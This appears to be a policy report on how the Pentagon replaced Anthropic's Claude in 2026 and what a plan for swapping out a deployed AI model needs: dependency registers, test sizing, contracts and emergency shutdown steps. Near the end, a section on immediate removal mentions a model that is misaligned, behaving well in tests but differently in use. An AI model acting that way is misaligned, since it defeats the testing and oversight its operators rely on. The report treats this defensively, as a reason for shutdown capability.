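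At the start of March the department began asking 25 "power users" which of the rival models they liked best, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Later that month Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, told Breaking Defense that the department had deployed OpenAI's model "in the last few weeks" and that Google's Gemini would be next. The OpenAI deployment was presumably on a classified network, because ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, until the end of August. Michael was "pretty confident" of replacing Claude before the deadline because he thought the four leading models were largely interchangeable.

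Stanley estimated in the same month that the move in the Iran operations had yet to begin. Both accounts can be true, because a model can run on a network for weeks before anyone connects it to Maven, Palantir's targeting software.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. The agreements covered Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight companies supply models, while others mainly supply cloud computing. SpaceX supplies Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI developed.

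It is less clear what the companies were allowed to do that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described their AI as approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). The official announcement supports the more cautious reading, because it committed the companies only to "provide resources to deploy" their products and gave no starting dates. Pentagon approval covers a particular system and mission, so a company with an agreement would still have needed an authorisation to operate for each system its model joined.

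OpenAI and SpaceX were further along than the other companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the military had deployed both companies' tools before May.

| Model | On GenAI.mil (unclassified) | On classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | December 2025, with newer versions in April 2026 | Next in line in March; agreement on 1 May; no public start date |
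| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 31 August 2026 | Deployed by March, according to Michael; Maven users had tried it by September |
| Grok (SpaceX) | 31 August 2026 | Deployed before May; Maven users had tried it by September |

SpaceX is an odd choice for a department worried about being cut off, because Musk reportedly had Starlink switched off over part of Ukraine in 2022, though the company disputes this. SpaceX couldn't switch off a copy of Grok running on the Pentagon's own networks, but it could stop delivering new versions.

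Michael said the group also included open-source companies, which he called a new effort for the department. If a company has published its model's weights, the Pentagon can keep a copy and go on using it whatever the company does later.

### ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil

The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, four days after Hegseth's original deadline. Both are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). They did not take over any work from Claude there, because Claude had never been on the portal.

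The launch is still a useful guide to how long such a launch can take. OpenAI had announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Staff waited nearly seven months, even though the supplier was willing, the portal already existed and the data were unclassified. Google, whose model was already on the portal, could update it sooner. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported on 27 April that two newer versions of Gemini were being added.

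ChatGPT Mil, the military version, offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants. The Department of War said more features would follow, and it intends the model for planning, policy, logistics and administration. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said the vast majority of military work is unclassified. The portal therefore probably matters more to most staff than what happened to Maven.

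With three models on one portal, people can also compare answers. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* invited users to get "a first, second and third opinion". Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, had told DefenseScoop in May that such comparisons help people learn that the systems don't all work the same way. She also wanted the department to train users not to delegate too much to the systems. Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analysts, because different models often make the same mistakes.

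### When Claude left Maven

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that all the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago" and that the department would finish by the end of the month (Vincent).

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. Its sources said that Claude had still been in Maven the week before. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article about the BBC's report on the South Korean news site iNews24, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It says the removal finished about two months after the planned end in late August. That figure is too high if the Pentagon finished when the BBC reported it, because 5 October is only about five weeks after late August.

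The two accounts agree that the phase-out ended around the 29 September deadline, but they differ by months on when Maven, the most important system, changed models. Maven serves many commands on more than one network, and some may have switched later than others, which could explain the gap. Alternatively, Palantir may have made another model the default in early summer and left Claude available for workflows that nobody had rebuilt. Or Michael may have counted a system as moved once its replacement was running, while the BBC's sources counted it only once Claude was gone.

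Michael ran the programme, so he was in a better position to know, but he also had reasons to make the move sound easy. He had negotiated with Anthropic, written the risk assessment behind the designation and given evidence in court, and the D.C. Circuit had yet to rule when he spoke. The BBC's sources were unnamed, but they made a specific claim about a recent week. Most likely, other models had taken over most of Maven's work by the summer, and Claude remained in some part of it until the deadline. If so, Michael was wrong to say that "all" of the work had moved.

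His figure of 90 per cent is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. If he meant systems, the remaining tenth could include some with thousands of users, and if he meant users, it could be spread across dozens of small systems, each needing its own approval. The hardest work in a migration often comes last, so the final tenth may have taken much more than a tenth of the effort.

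Even on the slower account, the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, sooner than the year or more estimated earlier in 2026. Officials probably sped up the approvals. But Defense One's sources were estimating the time needed to restore everything Claude did, and a system can move to a new model on time while its users are still fixing their prompts.

### Exemptions and the National Security Agency

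Davies could exempt a unit if its work was critical and had no viable alternative. One search found no formal exemption, though the department might well keep an exemption for classified work secret.

The clearest exception in practice was the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. On 19 April, 17 days after Davies had again ordered the removal of all Anthropic software, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. The British agencies that do similar work had access to Mythos too, through Britain's AI Security Institute, so an American agency that strictly obeyed the memo would have lacked a tool its closest ally had.

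The intelligence agencies' shortage of new chips, which The Decoder described, was another obstacle to changing models, besides approval. Operators of a classified network with older machines might have had to use a less capable replacement or wait for hardware, whatever their deadline. This could explain some of the work that had not moved by September, but Michael did not say which systems were involved.

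Neither he nor the Korean account of the BBC's report mentioned Mythos, so the statement that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products may be true of Claude in its ordinary military systems but not of the NSA.

### Whether the new models do the work as well

Michael told the reporters in September that the transition had "been great". He said troops using Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

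This may be true, but it is little evidence about which supplier is better. Maven's users were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a copy of Claude that was probably months old, since the department had little reason to install new versions from a company it was removing. People usually prefer a newer model, and these users might also have preferred a newer Claude. Grok's speed is easier to check, but a model can be fast because it is small or because it reasons less before it answers, and an analyst who has to correct more of its summaries will lose the time saved.

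In March Michael considered the models largely interchangeable, but by September he was saying that "they each have different attributes depending on the mission". The later view fits better with research on moving prompts between models. It also makes a count of moved workloads less informative, because a model that suits one mission may be a poor replacement in another.

The Pentagon's test with 25 power users measured which models people favoured, a weakness it shared with Michael's remarks. The sample was also small: if 15 of the 25 had preferred one model, the true share among all such users could plausibly have been anywhere from about 40 to 77 per cent. Experienced users are also good at rewording a prompt that fails, so they may not notice faults that would stop a beginner. The Star reported in May that some people in the department liked Claude for its ease of use and performance,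 which makes it less likely that everyone was glad to see it go.

The complaints on the other side are no stronger. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with Claude, using a personally paid subscription, produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it refers to GenAI.mil, not the classified networks. The official objected mainly to the portal, which had no API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model), could not work inside the official's email, and did not let the official build agents.

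Without an API, nobody can build a workflow in which one program passes its results to the next. A better model on the portal would therefore not restore the workflows that people had built with Claude on ordinary office systems.

The complaint about agents is harder to reconcile with other accounts. The War Department said in May that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and in July members of the portal's task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. The official may have lacked access to that feature, or may have meant programs that act across several systems, while the department was counting assistants that stay inside the portal.

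The department's usage figures don't settle the question either, because people ordered to use a tool will use it whether or not it helps them. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by May and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million. In December, Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

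A public comparison of the old and new models would require each model's error rate on the same tasks, or the time those tasks took before and after the change. None of the officials gave such figures. They also did not describe a mission that failed because of the change, but such a failure would be easy to miss. If a summary leaves out a ship, or an analyst needs three hours for a report that used to take two, the people involved may never connect it with the new model.

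## What a plan for replacing a deployed model would have to contain

A new model can be compared with the old one only if someone recorded how well the old one worked while it was still running. Much of a replacement plan consists of jobs like this, which are manageable in advance but hard or impossible once a removal order arrives.

Two sets of rules written for other systems cover much of what the plan needs. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) sets out seven steps for US agencies: writing a policy, working out how a disruption would affect their mission, preventing what they can, choosing ways to recover, writing the plan, rehearsing it and keeping it current. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial companies to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier whose service supports a critical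 function, and to identify an alternative.

Neither the NIST plan nor the European law fits a banned model exactly. A NIST plan ends by returning the system to normal operation, but after a ban the old model isn't restored, so the fallback has to become the normal system. The European law relies heavily on contracts between customers and suppliers, which a government can override.

### Finding what depends on the model

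The European law makes each company keep a register of its technology contracts and mark those that support critical functions. A military would need a more detailed register, because contracts do not list the prompts and workflows people have built. For each workflow, the register should give the model version, the host, the data it reads, the people or programs that use its output, and a person responsible for it.

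Companies under the European law must also consider whether long chains of subcontractors would stop them from monitoring a service. The Pentagon had this problem with Claude inside other companies' products. Months after the ban, it asked contractors to report such uses through an online form. It could instead ask all contractors to name the models they use when they sign a contract, and again whenever those models change.

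The number of entries could be very large. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse, who directs defence strategy at Google's public-sector business, wrote that users of the Pentagon's unclassified portal had built 100,000 custom agents. Three months earlier, the War Department had put the number in the hundreds of thousands, so the total is uncertain. At ten minutes each, describing 100,000 agents would take one person working full time about eight years.

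Usage logs can shorten the job by showing which agents people still use. But a rarely used agent may still do important work, so owners also need a way to flag it.

Marcuse advises the government to leave "vendor-locked ontologies or proprietary data schemas", meaning one contractor's private way of naming and organising data. Google would probably gain customers if the government followed this advice, but it is still useful because a prompt that refers to records by one contractor's labels may fail in another's application. The advice matters most when the application changes along with the model, since replacing only the model leaves those labels in place. According to Defense One (2026), Rand Waldron of Oracle's cloud business told Nextgov that defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services connect more easily.

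### How long each task can wait

Under the American guide, planners rate the harm an interruption would do as low, moderate or high. They also set a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption acceptable for the mission. For functions the government classes as essential, this limit is 12 hours or less.

The system itself has to be back sooner than that, because work piles up while it is down. Say a team receives *a* reports an hour, can read *b* an hour by hand, and can process *c* an hour with the model. After an outage of T hours, the team has caught up when

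T × [1 + (a − b) ÷ (c − a)]

hours have passed since the outage began. If 40 reports arrive each hour and the team can read 10 by hand or 60 with the model, this comes to 2.5T. To catch up within 12 hours, the team needs a working model after 4.8 hours. If the model came back after eight hours, the team would still be behind until the twentieth.

Planners should also set the minimum quality each task requires. A weaker model may be good enough to sort press reports overnight, so the team could keep its better fallback for intelligence that someone will act on within the hour.

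### People first, then a second model

According to NIST, manual work is typically acceptable only for short disruptions. Analysts can read the most urgent reports for a few hours, but they cannot keep up with a large volume of reports during a six-month phase-out. Important tasks therefore need a manual method for the first few hours and another model after that.

For physical disasters, the guide recommends backup sites at different levels of readiness. A "cold" site provides little more than space and power, a "warm" one has some equipment, and a "hot" one is ready to take over. The same idea could apply to models:

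| Harm if the task stops | Standby model | Rough time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| High | Approved, connected and already doing some of the real work | Minutes to hours |
| Moderate | Approved and installed, with a test every few months | Days |
| Low | Stored on the network or available under an existing contract, but not yet approved for the task | Weeks or months |

The amount of rehearsal should also depend on the harm. Under the guide, staff need only talk through an imagined disruption for low-impact systems. Moderate-impact systems need an exercise in which staff carry out their duties, and high-impact systems need a full switch to the backup site. For a targeting team, the equivalent would be turning off the main model during an exercise and finishing the work with the standby.

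Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm, recommends such drills because an organisation may believe it can change models when it has never tried. It also suggests models with published weights as a fallback in some highly controlled settings, even if they perform worse than the leading commercial models.

Routine upgrades could give teams some of the practice they need. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Teams that do this will regularly install, test and learn new models, and can time each step. But the strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Skipping tests would speed up the upgrade but leave the team without the results it needs for later comparison.

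### Prompts and test cases that can move

Teams should store prompts as plain text outside any supplier's tools and note why each instruction is there, so that a developer can tell which ones were needed only for the old model.

The test set should consist of real cases with answers that analysts have agreed on. It needs ordinary cases, rare ones and requests that a model might refuse. Some of the cases should be hidden from developers while they adjust the prompts, since they may otherwise write prompts that do well only on the test. If the model's output goes to another program, the test also has to check that the program can read it.

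A useful test needs more cases than most people would expect. Say the old model makes errors in 5 per cent of reports and an office wants to know if the new one makes errors in 7 per cent. At 1,000 reports a day, that is 20 more errors daily. The number of cases needed for each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. For 5 per cent significance, z₁ is 1.96, which means that two equally good models would appear different in only 5 per cent of tests. For 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.84, which gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

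n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

Checking 4,400 answers at three minutes each would take 220 hours, or just over a week for five analysts with the right clearances. A quick trial with 200 cases per model would detect the difference only about 13 per cent of the time.

Testing both models on the same reports can reduce the number of reports needed. If the new model repeats three in five of the old one's errors, about 1,200 reports are enough, because the test depends on the cases where only one model is wrong.

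The office also has to decide what counts as a pass. It could accept the new model only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error rates rules out an increase of two percentage points or more. If both models really make errors in 5 per cent of cases, testing each on about 1,900 cases gives the new one an 80 per cent chance of passing. This rule is better than requiring "no significant difference", which a model can meet simply because the test was too small.

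Averages are a poor measure of rare, serious errors, such as confusing a hospital with a barracks. If a model makes no such error in 2,200 cases, the true rate could still be about one in 730. At that rate, an office that processes 1,000 reports a day could see more than one such error a day, so people still have to check anything that could lead to a strike.

### Running both models and retraining users

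Before the switch, the old and new models should receive the same live reports for a few weeks while analysts use only the old model's answers. This can reveal problems that a fixed test set misses, such as trouble handling a new abbreviation or a sudden rush of reports.

Reviewers can start with the reports where the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 8 per cent of 1,000 daily reports, reviewers have 80 to read. They should also check a random sample of the others, because both models can give the same wrong answer. Running both models takes more computing power, which may be scarce on a classified network. An office without enough processors could run the new model overnight on the day's reports.

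Scientific American expected the switch to a new model to be hardest for the heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows. Training should start with them, and they can collect examples of the new model's mistakes, which other users need before the switch.

NIST recommends training recovery staff at least once a year, and well enough that they can do their jobs without the written plan. It also advises keeping a copy of the plan at the backup site. Someone has to update the plan's names, suppliers and test results after each change of model.

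### What fits into 131 days

The Pentagon allowed 180 days from 2 April 2026, which set a deadline of 29 September. When the Air Force issued its order to remove Claude, 131 of those days were left. One contractor had estimated that certification would take 12 to 18 months. A unit that needed that long would have had to start between late March and late September 2025 to meet the deadline, six to twelve months before the 180 days began.

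The Pentagon moved its classified work faster than that, but the same difficulty arises even with a shorter approval. The durations in the following table are illustrative and allow only 120 days for approval.

| Step | Days | Can it happen before an order? |
|---|---|---|
| List what depends on the model | 30 | Yes |
| Build a test set and record the old model's results | 45 | Yes; later only if the old model may still run |
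| Connect a second model and adjust the prompts | 30 | Yes |
| Approve the changed system | 120 | Yes |
| Run both models and retrain users | 30 | Partly |
| Remove the old model and check that it is gone | 14 | No |

The steps take 269 days if done one after another. A unit that had already listed its dependencies and built its tests would still need 194 days, or 164 if it had also connected its second model. It could finish within the 131 days available only if approval were also complete, which would reduce the total to 44 days and leave 87 for problems.

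Running the first three steps at the same time would shorten the process, but it would still take 209 days. A unit starting from nothing would therefore have missed the deadline even if the Air Force had passed on the order on 2 April. The slow start made things worse, but the lack of an approved second model was the larger problem.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June, the 67th day, that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. That left only 113 days for any system still waiting for the results.

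Listing the dependencies, building the tests, connecting a second model and getting it approved should therefore happen before any order to remove the first model. The best time is when the first model arrives, because engineers already have to write prompts and tests for it. European Union rules similarly require a financial company to consider, before signing a critical contract, whether it could easily replace the supplier.

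### Contract terms

The European law gives a useful starting point for contracts. It requires minimum notice periods, and suppliers of critical services must tell customers about anything that could seriously affect the service. The supplier must also keep providing it during a transition period long enough for the customer to move. When an incident occurs, the supplier has to help for free or at a price agreed in advance. For a deployed AI model, a military would need terms on at least the following:

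- Notice should last as long as the slowest important replacement. With the durations above, that would be 269 days without preparation and 44 with it.
- The supplier's engineers should remain available through the transition, at a fixed price. Anthropic offered such help in 2026, but only voluntarily.
- The agency should be able to keep running each approved version after the contract ends, and to store a sealed copy of its weights with the program that runs them.
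- The agency should own its prompts, test cases and any data used for further training, with the right to give them to another supplier.

Suppliers will be most reluctant to agree to the stored copy, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model. A supplier that already has a copy on an isolated network takes less additional risk if the spare is equally well guarded. The agency should occasionally load and run the copy to check that it still has suitable hardware, because the stored weights are useless without it.

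None of these terms would have delayed President Trump's order, because they bind only the supplier. The Pentagon could adopt an internal rule that whoever orders a removal must first see the list of high-impact tasks and how long it would take to replace the model in each. The rule would need an exception for emergencies.

### Cost, shared faults and fading skills

A backup model costs money for licences, processors and tests, and it takes up the time of officials who are already slow to approve one model. It also gives attackers another target. NIST advises agencies to weigh the cost of an interruption, which rises the longer it lasts, against the higher cost of a faster recovery. On that basis, an office with 100 workflows might keep a second model ready for the ten whose interruption would do the most harm, and accept delays in the rest.

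Officials can save some time by approving both models together, particularly if the models share an application and a test set. They should be more careful about having the models share a host, which makes approval easier but means a single hardware failure could stop both.

A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. This hardly matters if an agency loses the first model over a contract dispute, since the work is no worse than before. But if the agency removes the first model for giving wrong answers, the second has to pass a test on the questions the first got wrong. If it fails too, only people or a different method can take over.

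People may lose the skills they need for that. A Just Security article on the national security workforce cites research suggesting that constant use of AI might "deskill" endoscopists, the doctors who examine organs with a camera. This is only indirect evidence about analysts, because examining a patient is quite different from reading intelligence reports. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how AI could affect judgement in the armed forces. The essay is listed in CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

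The obvious remedy is regular practice without the model, though this reduces output. If manual work takes five times as long, a team that works without the model one day a month loses four-fifths of that day's output, or about 4 per cent of its output in a month with 20 working days. Teams whose work can wait longer may need only one such day every few months.

### Removing a model at once

Sometimes a military needs to remove a model within minutes. Attackers may have compromised it, or it may be much less reliable than it appeared in tests. It may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model could behave well in tests but differently in use, so users might have no warning.

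President Trump's order NSPM-11 bars supplier shut-offs but leaves the government free to stop its own systems. In an analysis with Horowitz, former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen reads the order's standards as requiring a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong". *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should be able to stop a critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep working if it has a dispute with the supplier.

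Returning to an earlier version is a good response to a faulty update. But if the agency suspects the supplier of sabotage or thinks the model is misaligned, the earlier version may have the same fault, so the agency needs a model from another company or a manual method.

The American guide lists an emergency shutdown switch among its preventive measures, next to smoke detectors and spare generators. For a language model, the switch belongs between the applications and the host, where the agency can block all requests without turning off the databases. A safe removal would then go roughly as follows:

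1. Block new requests and cancel the model's permission to use other systems.
2. Finish or reverse any change that a workflow has only half made.
3. Start the fallback, beginning with the tasks that can wait least.
4. Tell everyone who relies on the model's output.
5. Save the weights and logs on an isolated machine for investigators.
6. Recheck earlier output, starting with anything that still affects a decision.

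Workflows that change data need particular care. If a workflow deletes the old list of protected sites before writing the new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves no list. Engineers can prevent this by making the workflow keep the old list until the new one is complete.

The last step, checking the model's past work, could take the longest. If a fault went unnoticed for 30 days in an office that processes 1,000 reports a day, 30,000 reports would be suspect. At five minutes each, 20 analysts would need about three weeks to check them. Logs that link each report to a model version and to the decisions based on it would let the analysts start with the reports that influenced important decisions. Other staff would also have to examine any software the model wrote.

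Making a model easy to shut down also creates a risk, because an intruder or a nervous official could cut off a headquarters from its model during an attack. One precaution would be to let local commanders stop the model only for their own units, and to require two senior officials to stop it everywhere. Rehearsing the fallback also limits the damage if someone shuts the model down because of a false alarm.

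### Immediate removal, phase-out or exemption

Whether to remove a suspect model immediately or keep it until a replacement is ready depends on which is more dangerous each day, using the model or working without it. Suppose the team expects *q* serious failures a day with the model and *d* with its fallback. If the replacement takes *T* days, a phase-out leads to about *q* × *T* failures and immediate removal to about *d* × *T*. Immediate removal is therefore safer whenever *q* is greater than *d*, however long the replacement takes, provided the failures are equally serious.

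For example, a team might expect one serious failure every 50 days from a suspect model and one every 10 days from working by hand. Over 60 days, it would expect 1.2 failures if it kept the model and 6 if it switched to manual work. If the team had a tested second model that failed once every 200 days, it would expect 0.3 failures by switching to that model immediately. A good fallback therefore makes removal less harmful and makes it sensible to remove a model on weaker suspicions.

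| Option | Least risky when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | The model may be compromised or misaligned, or a tested fallback is ready | Important work stops, or people rush the replacement |
| Phase-out | The model still works well, the reason is legal or commercial, and the replacement needs time | The model fails before the deadline, or teams wait too long to start |
| Continued use under exemption | The model is trustworthy, the mission cannot stop, and no fallback is good enough | The exemption becomes permanent because nobody builds a replacement |

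The public evidence favored a phase-out for Claude. The California court found no sign of sabotage, so q was probably low. The military was at war and had no second model ready, so d was high.

An agency can end some uses of a model before others. It could immediately stop a suspect model from changing databases or ranking targets, but let it translate newspapers for another month. To do this, engineers must be able to withdraw the model's permissions one at a time, and the agency must be sure that the newspaper translations do not feed into a target list.

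An exemption should name the replacement, the person responsible for it and the date of the next test. It should end early if q rises above d, which can happen if the model gets a new kind of access, investigators find a fault, or the fallback improves. If the replacement is not ready when the exemption expires, the officials renewing the exemption should have to explain what work has happened since they granted it.
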